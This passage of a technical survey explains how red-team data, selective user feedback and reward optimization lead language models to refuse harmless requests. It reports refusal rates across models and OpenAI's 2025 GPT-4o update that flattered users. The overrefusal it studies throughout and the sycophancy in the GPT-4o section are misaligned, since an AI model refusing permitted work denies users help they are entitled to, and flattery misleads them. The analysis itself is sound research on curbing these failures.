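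What a reward model learns from extra red-team prompts also depends on which responses annotators prefer. If they prefer an explanation to a flat refusal, the extra prompts will teach that preference. A reward model that does not account well for the prompt might then give high scores to unwanted explanations on harmless requests, which would still annoy users.

### Single words in current models

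Newer models are still sensitive to individual words. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, studied eight open models from the Qwen3.5, Llama 3.2, Gemma 4 and Phi-4 families, with up to 27 billion parameters. In harmless prompts that each model refused, they replaced one word with a synonym not associated with harm, which lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points. Replacing a word that had little influence on refusal changed the rate by at most 2 points, so rewording in general does not explain the effect.

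Zhang and colleagues also ranked about 71,600 words by how far each one moved the internal state of Qwen3.5-4B towards refusal when added to a harmless prompt. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes ranked highest. Adding the top 10 words to prompts that the model almost never refused raised the refusal rate by 37 points, compared with adding neutral words of similar length. This result is weaker evidence of overrefusal than the synonym result, because a request that ends in a slur is no longer plainly harmless, and the model treated the added word as part of the request in almost all of its refusals.

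The top of this ranking resembles the vocabulary of Anthropic's red-team prompts. The resemblance proves little about the cause, because Zhang and colleagues did not examine training data and note that their work does not show that safety training creates the sensitivity. The models could also have learned it from ordinary pretraining text.

Kim and Kim provide better evidence on the cause because they controlled the training data. In the experiment that tied the refusal statement to one word at a time, compliance fell most clearly on harmless requests with that word. A cue may also affect prompts that do not contain it. Compliance with harmless requests about money fell from 60% to 42% when the statement was tied to "drug", "kill", "steal" or "shoot", and to 36% when it was tied to "money" itself.

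They also examined which words in 79 harmless XSTest prompts most affected the beginning of Llama's reply. After training on answers with both a refusal statement and reasons, the most influential words were risky ones in 48 prompts and largely irrelevant to the request in another 24. After training on the reasons alone, the most influential words carried the meaning of the request in 78 of the 79 prompts. Annotators' instructions cannot explain the difference, because no annotator chose between answers. However, the experiment varied the answers rather than the share of red-team prompts.

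### Harmless wording in harmful prompts

Harmless words can become cues too, not just alarming ones. A harmful request usually contains much harmless text, such as "Can you help me" or "create a video". If every training prompt with this text leads to a refusal, the text predicts refusal just as well as the harmful part does. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls such harmless wording a refusal trigger.

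To extract the triggers, they had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training prompt and then rewrite the prompt, changing only what was necessary to remove the harm. For example, a request for the steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for the steps to open one and retrieve documents "legally and securely". They then submitted the new prompt to GPT-4o and repeated the extraction if it declined to answer.

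GPT-4o also paraphrased each trigger at three levels. The first kept every event and object, the second could drop one, and the third could drop any number. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that had most of its refusals removed. One run used only harmful prompts with refusals as answers. Another added harmless prompts with helpful answers, which carried 80% of the weight in the loss. The table shows how often the model refused the harmless triggers and their paraphrases.

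| Prompt | Before fine-tuning | Refusal examples only | With helpful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal trigger | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Level 1 paraphrase | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Level 2 paraphrase | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Level 3 paraphrase | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The middle column is little help in judging the effect of wording, because a model trained only on refusals has no examples of when to comply, just as a sample of only sick people can't be used to learn who stays healthy. The last column is more informative, because refusals became less common as the prompts moved away from the original wording. Llama 2, trained with a slightly different method, had a similar decline, from 67% to 32%. But before fine-tuning, its refusal rate already dropped from 22% to 3% across the same prompts, so the training did not cause all of that decline.

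Xue and colleagues looked for the same pattern inside Llama 2 after training it on refusals alone. At each layer, a model represents a prompt as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The researchers compared the hidden states for the triggers with those for harmless prompts from Koala, a collection of ordinary user requests. They used cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, and averaged it over the layers from the 15th onward. For each request, they took the 5, 10, 15 or 20 most similar triggers. For all four numbers of triggers, the requests that the model refused were closer to the triggers than those it answered.

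This fits the idea that refusals spread from the training prompts to similar harmless ones. But it is a correlation, and the triggers closely resemble the harmful prompts they come from. The refused requests might have been just as close to those prompts, in which case the leftover wording would have no special role. Some of the similarity may also come from pretraining.

### Answering the triggers

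To remedy this, Xue and colleagues paired the triggers, the leftover wording that had appeared only in harmful prompts, with helpful answers and used them as the harmless part of the training data. Once the data includes a harmless copy of each prompt, that wording no longer predicts refusal, and the model has to rely on the harmful part.

They compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. The table gives the results for the same version of Llama 3.

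| Test | Before fine-tuning | With Alpaca | With triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, Koala | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Refusals, JailbreakBench (harmless part) | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| Refusals, school mathematics | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Refusals, OR-Bench (hard prompts) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests that succeeded, SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Harmful requests that succeeded, HEx-PHI | 84.6% | 0.0% | 2.1% |

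Compared with Alpaca, the triggers greatly reduced overrefusal but did not eliminate it, and they made the model modestly less safe. Refusals fell below the level before fine-tuning in only 2 of Xue and colleagues' 20 comparisons across four training set-ups, although they write that their method brings refusals below that level. The model still refused more than half of the hard OR-Bench prompts. Safety also fell further in a set-up that used reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward, where 25.3% of the harmful SORRY-Bench requests succeeded, compared with 8.2% under Alpaca.

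The comparison with Alpaca may make the remedy look more effective than it is. A model trained on 22,000 answered instructions should not refuse 96% of school mathematics problems, which contain hardly any alarming words, so the refusal examples seem to have dominated that training run. A better-balanced mix with Alpaca might have done less damage. The keyword search for refusals is also crude, as it was in the audit of Anthropic's data.

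Another comparison avoids the first of these problems by replacing the triggers with paraphrases of them. When Xue and colleagues built the harmless examples from level 2 paraphrases, refusals on Koala rose from 21% to 55%. With level 3 paraphrases they reached 60%, slightly more than with Alpaca. The success rate of harmful requests on SORRY-Bench fell from 8.0% to 3.5% with level 2 and 4.2% with level 3. No annotators chose between answers, and the harmful examples stayed the same, so the difference comes from which harmless prompts accompanied them. Developers who add harmless prompts to offset a red-team batch should therefore word them similarly to that batch and check how many more harmful requests then succeed.

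## Flagged failures and feedback that users choose to give

Testers write red-team prompts before anyone knows how the model will answer them. Developers also collect examples from conversations in which the model has already given a bad answer. These examples reach the training data only if somebody reacts to the answer, so the data depend on which mistakes the current model makes and on who reports them.

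### From a flag to a preference pair

After an answer is flagged, the developer needs a better answer to the same prompt. A person or another model can write one, or the developer can sample new answers from the current model until one is good enough. The developer then adds the pair to the training data, with the better answer labeled as chosen and the flagged answer as rejected.

Every pair made in this way is a comparison that the current model lost. Many of its other answers would have beaten a rewritten version, but only flagged answers are rewritten. The data therefore contain some of the model's losses and none of its wins, which in case-control terms makes the log-selection bias infinite. The reward model can then reduce its training loss by giving a low score to anything that identifies a text as the current model's.

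Harmless habits of style are good indicators of whether the current model or a person wrote an answer. The following derivation uses assumed rates and the density-ratio result, by which an answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability among the chosen answers to its probability among the rejected ones. Suppose the current model ends 70% of its answers with an offer of further help, and the people who write the corrections end 10% of theirs that way. Users neither like nor dislike these offers. Factual errors occur in 80% of the flagged answers and 20% of the corrections. Within each group, errors and closing offers are independent.

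| Answer | Share of corrections (chosen) | Share of flagged answers (rejected) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no closing offer | 72% | 6% | 2.48 |
| Error, no closing offer | 18% | 24% | −0.29 |
| Correct, closing offer | 8% | 14% | −0.56 |
| Error, closing offer | 2% | 56% | −3.33 |

An answer with an error now scores slightly higher than a correct answer that ends with an offer of help. The offer lowers the score by 3.04 and the error by 2.77, although nobody flagged an answer because of the offer. The same calculation applies to refusal wording. If the flagged answers are harmful and the corrections come from a model that opens every refusal with an apology, both the apology and the decision to refuse raise the score.

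The size of this effect depends on who supplies the corrections. If the developer draws them from the current model, the closing offer appears in 70% of both groups and receives no penalty. Its effect also cancels if an editor fixes the error and leaves the ending alone, although the formula does not strictly apply to edited pairs. However, the current model may be unable to produce good answers to the prompts on which it fails.

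The mix of flags also matters, because some mistakes are easier to catch than others. Suppose that in one month a model complies with 100 harmful requests and refuses 1,000 harmless ones. A classifier flags 80 of the harmful answers, but users flag only 20 of the mistaken refusals, since most of them rephrase or leave instead. Refusals are then the preferred response in 80 of the 100 new pairs, although 1,000 of the 1,100 mistakes were refusals. The flagging rates of 80% and 2% give b = ln(0.8/0.02), or 3.69. As with extra red-team prompts, this skew misleads a reward model only if it cannot fully distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

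### Who presses the button

Thumbs up, thumbs down, copies and clicks are easy to collect, but users decide when to give them. The probability that an answer receives feedback is called its propensity. The term comes from causal inference, and recommender system researchers use it for the same problem with ratings of films or products. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) explains that an average over the observed reactions is unbiased if the missing ones are missing at random, and that selection by users breaks this condition.

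People usually worry about voluntary feedback because users with strong reactions are more likely to give it. Suppose that 1% of mildly satisfied users press a feedback button, compared with 10% of delighted users and 30% of annoyed ones. The table applies these invented rates to 10,000 plain answers and 10,000 effusive ones.

| | Plain answers | Effusive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly satisfied users | 9,500 | 5,000 |
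| Delighted users | 100 | 4,000 |
| Annoyed users | 400 | 1,000 |
| Satisfied users, mildly or more | 96% | 90% |
| Thumbs up | 105 | 450 |
| Thumbs down | 120 | 300 |
| Thumbs up as a share of all feedback | 47% | 60% |

The feedback greatly understates satisfaction with both styles, and it also ranks them in the wrong order if the developer's aim is to satisfy as many users as possible. (A developer who valued delight much more than mild satisfaction might prefer the effusive style anyway.)

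The standard remedy, inverse propensity weighting, multiplies each observed reaction by 1/p, where p is its propensity, the probability that it enters the data. Each reaction then counts once on average, because it enters with probability p and counts 1/p times when it does. Each mildly satisfied user who pressed thumbs up counts as 100 users, each delighted one as 10 and each annoyed one as 3.3. For the plain answers, this gives 95 × 100 + 10 × 10 = 9,600 satisfied users and 120 × 3.3 ≈ 400 annoyed ones, which match the true counts.

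However, a thumbs up does not show whether the user was delighted or mildly satisfied. A developer can use the logs to estimate how often each kind of answer receives any feedback, which is 2.25% of the time for plain answers and 7.5% for effusive ones. Weighting feedback by the inverse of these rates restores the balance between the two styles, but all the feedback on plain answers gets the same weight, so 47% of it is still positive. The weights correct for differences in how often answers attract feedback, but bias remains if the users who react to a given prompt and answer have different opinions from those who don't.

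To go further, the developer needs some ratings that users did not volunteer. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) describes methods that use a small set of unbiased ratings to correct propensities estimated from a large biased set. A chat service could ask randomly chosen users to rate randomly chosen answers, although some would ignore the request.

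### Correcting for mistakes and missing reactions together

*CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies propensity weighting to reward models trained on clicks, copies and upvotes. It addresses both mistakes in the recorded reactions and users' tendency to react more often to responses they feel strongly about.

For the mistakes, they replace the ordinary loss with a surrogate that models how the errors arise. A common correction of this kind works as follows. Suppose 10% of satisfied users who react are recorded as dissatisfied and 5% of dissatisfied ones as satisfied. Write L₊ for the loss on an answer if its true label is "good" and L₋ for the loss if it is "bad". The training loss is then

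(0.95 · L₊ − 0.10 · L₋)/0.85 for a recorded "good", and

(0.90 · L₋ − 0.05 · L₊)/0.85 for a recorded "bad".

A truly good answer is labeled "good" 90% of the time and "bad" 10% of the time. In the average, the L₋ terms cancel, leaving exactly L₊. The same holds for bad answers with the signs reversed. The method therefore needs the error rates, or good estimates of them.

For the missing reactions, Wang, Pan and colleagues divide by the propensity. Together, the two corrections give a training loss of the form

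(1/N) · sum over answers with feedback of (corrected loss/p),

where N counts all the answers, including those without feedback. An earlier method for recommender systems, in *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback* (2024), also combines a surrogate loss with a correction for missing ratings. If both the error rates and the propensities are right, the average of this loss equals the loss the developer would have computed from everyone's true opinion.

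Wang, Pan and colleagues report gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two safety tests, for policies trained with their reward models. These gains come from correcting both mistakes and selection, so we can't tell from them how much the weighting contributed. The experiments used benchmark datasets, in which the selective feedback was most likely simulated. The weights also depend on the response, so they are the same for two users who feel differently about it. The problem with the 47% would therefore remain unless the strength of a user's feeling can be predicted from the text.

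Like *CausalRM*, *CleanRM* (2026) needs the error rates. It points out that existing corrections assume a uniform error rate, although the rate varies between prompts and answers, and it estimates the varying rates using a few clean labels. Its limitations include the cost of those labels and the lack of support for preference pairs, as it so far scores only single answers.

### Learning from copies

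Copying an answer suggests that the user found it useful, but a user may also like an answer without copying it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, give the example of users who copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy anything from an open-ended conversation, however much they enjoyed it. Their method, ImplicitRM, assumes that a user copies an answer if and only if they like it and are inclined to act. In symbols, Y = Y* · T, where Y* is 1 if the user likes the answer, T is 1 if the user is inclined to act, and Y is 1 if the user copies the answer.

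An answer without a copy then belongs to one of three groups. The user disliked it and would have copied a better one, liked it but was not inclined to copy, or disliked it and would not have copied anything. ImplicitRM estimates the probability of each group from two numbers, the probability q that the user likes the answer and the propensity t. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the user liked an answer without copying it is

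q(1 − t)/(1 − qt).

With q = 0.6, this is 13% if t = 0.9 and 57% if t = 0.1. A missing copy is strong evidence against an answer when users copy nearly everything they like, but it becomes very weak evidence as copying gets rare.

Two small networks on top of the same frozen language model estimate q and t. In each round of training, the program uses the current estimates to compute the group probabilities for a batch of answers, then holds those probabilities fixed while it updates both estimates. An uncopied answer with q = 0.6 and t = 0.1 counts as 57% liked and 43% disliked in the update. The network for q becomes the reward model.

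Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct. This condition is hard to meet because the copies determine only the product qt. A copying rate of 30% fits q = 0.6 and t = 0.5, but also q = 0.3 and t = 1. Their equations imply that exchanging q and t leaves the likelihood unchanged, and the two networks have the same architecture and input. Which network learns what users like must therefore depend on something other than the copies, such as the starting values or when training stops.

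In experiments, the method still recovered the true labels better than its competitors. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the predictions explain.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every uncopied answer as bad | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Best earlier method on each dataset | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
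| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Weighting alone barely helped, and on HelpSteer it did worse than no correction. Wang, Yang and colleagues say such methods do poorly because they treat uncopied answers as bad. The best earlier methods, which allow for hidden good answers or for wrong labels, already achieved most of the improvement. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's advantage over no correction fell from about 0.65 when a tenth of the good answers had visible feedback to about 0.10 when nine tenths did.

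Wang, Yang and colleagues simulated users' copying in these experiments, using three datasets that contain a rating for every answer. A simulated user who liked an answer always acted, and one who disliked it acted half the time. The researchers then randomly hid or restored feedback on good answers to reach a chosen level. By this description, a good answer to a factual question was as likely to be copied as a good reply in an open conversation, so the simulation left out the variation that motivated the method. R² fell when the researchers froze the propensity network, which they take as evidence that propensities vary between answers. In this simulation, the fall may only show that the frozen values were wrong.

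They also trained policies against the reward models from PKU-SafeRLHF. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the safety score rose from 0.84 without correction to 0.93 with ImplicitRM on HarmBench, and from 0.77 to 0.88 on WildGuardMix. However, the "preference" in this dataset was a rating of how severe an answer's harm was. The judge model's instructions were to count firm refusals as safe, even curt ones, and none of the tests used harmless requests. A policy that refused everything would have scored perfectly, so we can't tell from these gains whether the correction affected overrefusal.

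### Feedback from real conversations

Real feedback can train a useful reward model even without correcting for propensities. *WildReward* (2026) extracted 186,000 instances of feedback from WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots, and trained a reward model on them without preference pairs. The model matched or exceeded conventional reward models on standard tests. Feedback from more users produced a stronger model, and a separate step to validate refusals also helped. Some such check seems necessary because users may well complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request.

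Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had less success in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. Learning from the feedback in users' messages improved results on MTBench, a set of short questions written by people, but not on the longer and more complex questions in WildBench. Neither project compared the people who gave feedback with those who didn't, so we can't tell how much selection distorted the scores.

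The best-known failure involving user ratings was an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released in late April 2025. The update made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

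OpenAI gave a longer account on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the ratings.

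Before release, the offline evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

This account is evidence that user ratings can reward the wrong behavior, but it doesn't show whether the users who pressed a button differed from the others. Users as a whole may prefer agreement in the moment. If so, collecting a rating from every user on every answer would have had the same effect. Propensity weighting would not have helped either, because at best it recovers the average opinion of all users, which would also favor agreement.

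### Answers that never receive feedback

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's causal account of preference learning sets out the conditions that feedback of this kind must meet for a reward model to generalise from it reliably. They treat the answers a person sees as a treatment and the stated preference as its outcome, as in a medical study. They require that every relevant combination of features can appear, that the recorded preference is the one the person would give to those answers, and that nothing unrecorded influences both which texts people see and how they judge them.

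Chat logs may not meet the last of these conditions, because users write their own prompts. A security engineer asks more questions about break-ins than most people and may also dislike refusals more. If the log does not record the person's occupation, the reward model could learn that refusals are bad answers to questions about break-ins, when the data only show that security engineers dislike them. For reasons like this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend targeted interventions, in which researchers decide what data to collect instead of relying on what users happen to provide.

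Weighting also works only if every relevant kind of answer has some chance of receiving feedback. As the propensity approaches zero, the weights grow without limit. If one answer in 10,000 of some type receives a reaction, that reaction gets a weight of 10,000, and a single accidental tap can outweigh everything else known about the type. Developers can cap the weights, but then the rare reactions count for too little and some of the bias returns.

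If the propensity is exactly zero, there are no observations to weight. Refusals come close to this in copying data, because hardly anyone copies a refusal, even one they accept as right. A developer who treats uncopied answers as bad will teach the reward model that refusals are bad on every prompt. ImplicitRM avoids that mistake, but if t = 0, the formula above gives a probability of q that the user liked the uncopied answer, and q is the estimate the method started from. Training on such answers then leaves q unchanged, whether users accept 5% of refusals or 95%. More copying data would not help, so the developer would have to ask users who received a refusal what they thought of it.

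## From a skewed reward model to a policy that refuses too much

Users experience a reward model only through the behavior of the policy trained on its scores. The same refusal bonus can leave a policy almost unchanged or make it refuse most borderline requests, depending largely on how strongly the developer optimizes for a high score and how often the policy refused before this training.

### How a bonus becomes a refusal

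In the standard procedure, training maximises the expected score minus a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model. Papers on the subject usually write the strength of the penalty as β. (It is the λ in r − λ·KL and has nothing to do with regression slopes.) According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the best policy under this objective is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

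where π_ref is the starting model and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score.

The formula is easy to check when a prompt has only two possible answers, a refusal and a helpful reply. Let p be the policy's probability of refusing, p₀ the starting model's, and Δ the refusal's score minus the helpful reply's. Apart from a constant, the objective is p·Δ − β·KL. Its derivative with respect to p is zero when

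ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + Δ/β.

Training therefore adds Δ/β to the log-odds of refusing. A selection bonus b raises Δ by b, so it multiplies the odds of refusing by exp(b/β). This multiplier is exact even if some refusals score higher than others, as long as every refusal receives the same bonus.

The following rates are calculated, not measured. For the team that kept every refusal win and one compliance win in eight, b = ln 8. On harmless prompts, refusals score 0.69 higher than helpful answers under the skewed reward model, but 1.39 lower under the true scores. On harmful prompts, the lead of refusals grows from 2.20 to 4.28. We assume that the starting model refuses 1% of the harmless prompts and 10% of the harmful ones, and that all answers of one type have the same score.

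| β | Harmless prompts refused, all pairs kept | Harmless prompts refused, after selection | Harmful prompts refused, all pairs kept | Harmful prompts refused, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 2.0% | 50% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 0.06% | 3.9% | 90% | 99.8% |
| 0.1 | under 0.0001% | 91% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At β = 1 the selection does roughly what the team wanted. It raises refusals of harmful prompts from 50% to 89%, and refusals of harmless ones by less than two percentage points. At β = 0.1 the multiplier is 8¹⁰, or about a billion. The selection then only does damage, because the policy would have refused the harmful prompts anyway.

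With a penalty this weak, even mild selection can greatly increase refusals when annotators are evenly split between a refusal and a helpful answer. Keeping only 63% of the comparisons that the helpful answer won gives b = 0.46, which at β = 0.1 is enough to raise the refusal rate from 1% to 50%. On a plainly harmless request, the helpful answer still outscores the refusal even after the one-in-eight selection, so training makes refusals rarer.

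Because only the ratio Δ/β matters, doubling all the score gaps has the same effect as halving β. The way a developer builds the pairs can therefore change the policy without changing the ranking of answers. In the earlier example of best-of-N training pairs, a judge always ranked refusals of a harmful prompt first, and the learned gap was 0.75 for N = 2 and 2.48 for N = 8. With β = 0.5 and a starting refusal rate of 10%, the trained policy would refuse 33% of the time for N = 2 and 94% for N = 8.

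The starting model also affects how often the policy refuses. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the penalty carries the starting model's biases into the policy even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. If the starting model in the example had refused 20% of the harmless prompts instead of 1%, the skewed scores would have produced a refusal rate of 33% at β = 1, not 2%. A developer therefore can't infer b from the policy's refusal rate alone, since earlier fine-tuning on written refusals may have caused many of the refusals.

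Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a term that rewards varied answers, so that the policy's probabilities match the reward model's preferences. In their experiments, this reduced the mismatch by about 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B, compared with standard training. The new term would not remove the effect of selection, because a policy that exactly matches a skewed reward model's preferences also reproduces the bonus.

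### Choosing the best of several answers

A developer can also use the reward model without training the policy on it. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to the user's prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. If refusals outscore helpful answers, the user gets a refusal whenever at least one of the n answers is a refusal. With a starting refusal rate of 1%, the probability is

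1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 3.9% for n = 4, 15% for n = 16 and 47% for n = 64. With the true scores, the user would get a refusal only if all n answers were refusals, which would practically never happen.

Here, the refusal rate is 47% whether refusals score 0.01 or 3 points higher than helpful answers, and a bonus too small to reverse the ranking has no effect. Under the KL penalty, however, any increase in b raises the refusal rate to some extent.

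Both calculations treat all helpful answers as equally good, which exaggerates the damage. Suppose instead that one helpful answer in twenty scores a point above the others, and so above the refusals too. The refusal rate then falls from 91% to 0.9% at β = 0.1, and from 47% to 1.9% with best-of-64, because strong selection for high scores now favours those answers. At β = 1 the rate barely changes. Overrefusal from a bonus should therefore be worst on requests where the best helpful answer scores little more than an ordinary one.

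### Training directly on the pairs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It starts from the formula for the best policy and solves it for the score:

r(x, y) = β · ln(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β · ln Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so the last term cancels. Replacing the scores in the usual loss gives

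loss = −ln σ(β · ln(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β · ln(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))).

The developer doesn't need a separate reward model, because they can compute each answer's score from how far the policy has raised or lowered that answer's probability.

DPO produces the same shift because it fits the same win shares. On harmless prompts in the one-in-eight data, the loss is lowest when the refusal's term minus the helpful answer's term equals 0.69, the log-odds that the refusal wins in the kept pairs. Solving for the policy gives the same refusal rates as before: 2.0%, 3.9% and 91% at the three values of β. The developer can still check for the problem by computing the implied scores on mixed pairs that nobody selected by label.

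This equality holds only at the optimum and for prompts that the data cover. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes new answers during training and the reward model scores them, whereas DPO learns from stored pairs. Rafailov and colleagues leave open how well a DPO policy generalises beyond its data compared with one trained on an explicit reward. The two methods could therefore extend the same bonus to new prompts differently.

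### When the policy moves away from the data

The answer pairs used to train a reward model often come from the starting model. As the policy changes, its answers resemble those pairs less and less, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attribute this to misspecification, meaning that the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly. The approximation that best fits the starting model's answers is generally not the best one for the current policy's answers, even with unlimited labels on the starting model's answers.

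For refusals the mismatch could be large. If the starting model refuses 1% of harmless prompts, only about 2% of randomly drawn pairs on those prompts are mixed, with one refusal and one helpful answer. If the policy later refuses half of them, half of its pairs would be mixed, and its training would depend heavily on a comparison that was rare in the reward model's data. The policy may also produce kinds of answers that were rare in that data, such as a helpful reply that opens with an apology, and a bonus for refusal wording would raise their scores too.

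Ackermann and colleagues correct for the mismatch without collecting new labels. They weight each old pair by how much more likely the current policy is to produce it than the starting model was:

w = π(chosen) · π(rejected) / (π_start(chosen) · π_start(rejected)).

The corrected method then retrains the reward model with these weights and continues training the policy. On a summarisation task, summaries from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary reinforcement learning and 73.6% after three stages of the corrected method. On a chatbot task, a Qwen model improved from 66.1% to 69.5% in a single run. A large reward model judged the outputs in place of people.

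The weights may not account for the whole gain. At each stage, Ackermann and colleagues also measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, which lets the policy move further. Raw weights vary enormously, so in the language-model experiments they raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into about 1.01.

This correction would not remove a selection bonus in any case. The probability that the chosen answer wins appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the full weight and cancels, so weighting does not change the win shares in the selected data. If the Bradley–Terry model fits those shares exactly, the retrained reward model still learns r + b.

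### How refusals grow with the safety data

If safety examples make a policy refuse too much, adding more of them should increase overrefusal. In *Equilibrate RLHF*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct on about 260,000 general examples mixed with varying numbers of safety examples. They divided harmful prompts into those with explicit harmful content but no bad intent, those with bad intent but no explicit harmful content, and those with both.

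As the amount of safety data grew, the share of safe answers to prompts with bad intent rose quickly and then levelled off. For explicit content it kept rising, and Tan and colleagues suggest that the model's limited knowledge of harmful things restricted its performance there. The average score on general tests tended to fall. Tan and colleagues estimate that uncurated data would need at least 60,000 safety examples for the best safety results, an amount that clearly reduced helpfulness.

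They then compared DPO on 20,000 and 60,000 safety examples with their own method on 14,000 curated ones. The curated set had 10,000 prompts with explicit content, 3,000 with bad intent and 1,000 with both. The table shows safe answers to 10,000 difficult real prompts from a search app, along with average accuracy on general tests.

| Model | Training | Safe answers | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
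| Llama-3-8B | None added | 53.8% | 67.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | DPO, 20,000 safety examples | 70.9% | 67.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | DPO, 60,000 safety examples | 77.6% | 59.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Own method, 14,000 curated | 90.2% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2-7B | None added | 54.5% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | DPO, 20,000 safety examples | 69.9% | 79.3% |
| Qwen2-7B | DPO, 60,000 safety examples | 76.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | Own method, 14,000 curated | 90.8% | 80.4% |

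The first 20,000 safety examples, about 7% of the mix, lowered scores on the general tests by almost nothing. Increasing them to 60,000, or 19%, reduced scores by 7 to 8 points. Tan and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that the model had become "over safe". But these tests consist of questions about subjects such as mathematics, science and programming, and the main results include no refusal rate for harmless prompts. Qwen's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 88% to 79%, which could reflect refusals or worse mathematics. The safety score can't show which, because it counts every harmless response as safe, so a model that refused everything would score 100%.

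The comparison between 14,000 and 60,000 examples also changes two things. Tan and colleagues selected the examples more carefully, and they replaced ordinary DPO with a version that uses reward scores to ignore some of the training signal. In a separate comparison that used 14,000 examples for both methods, their version still produced safer answers than DPO, so curation cannot explain all of the improvement.

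Earlier work had shown that a much smaller share of refusals can change a model's behaviour. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, a paper by Huawei researchers, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi et al., 2023) found that when about 5% of the fine-tuning examples were refusals, models often responded safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* repeated this recipe on newer models, using 20,000 general instructions and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B then responded safely to more than 90% of toxic prompts, but they also refused many harmless ones. Qwen2.5-7B refused 34% of the safe prompts in XSTest and 66% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, while Llama-3-8B refused 21% and 41%.

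During training, refusals of toxic and harmless prompts rose together. Similarly, Chehbouni and colleagues found that refusals of safe prompts jumped when they added red-team pairs to helpful-only data. The joint rise is better evidence about overrefusal than Tan and colleagues' benchmark scores, though it comes from training a model to imitate written refusals rather than from training on preference pairs.

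### Refusal rates in newer models

Llama 2, released in 2023, became the standard example of overrefusal. With the original system prompt, its largest chat model fully refused 38% of the safe XSTest prompts. The audit by Al Hasan and Biswas used different judges and smaller versions of Llama 2. In that audit, Llama-2-7B refused 9.8% of safe prompts, Llama-3-8B 4.2%, Llama-3.1-8B 3.8%, and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B 0.7%.

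Developers' own tests have shown for some time that commercial models rarely refuse benign requests. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives refusal rates of 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Opus 4, a difference smaller than the margin of error. The rate does not always fall with each release. The LessWrong essay *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reports 0.23% for Opus 4.5 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, with most of the refusals on prompts about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking.

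The 2026 system cards show similar results. Anthropic reports very low overrefusal for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and one of the lowest rates of any recent model for Claude Opus 5. In September it reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics. Overrefusal remains harder to avoid in cybersecurity. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 5 as a coding agent, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also overrefused more.

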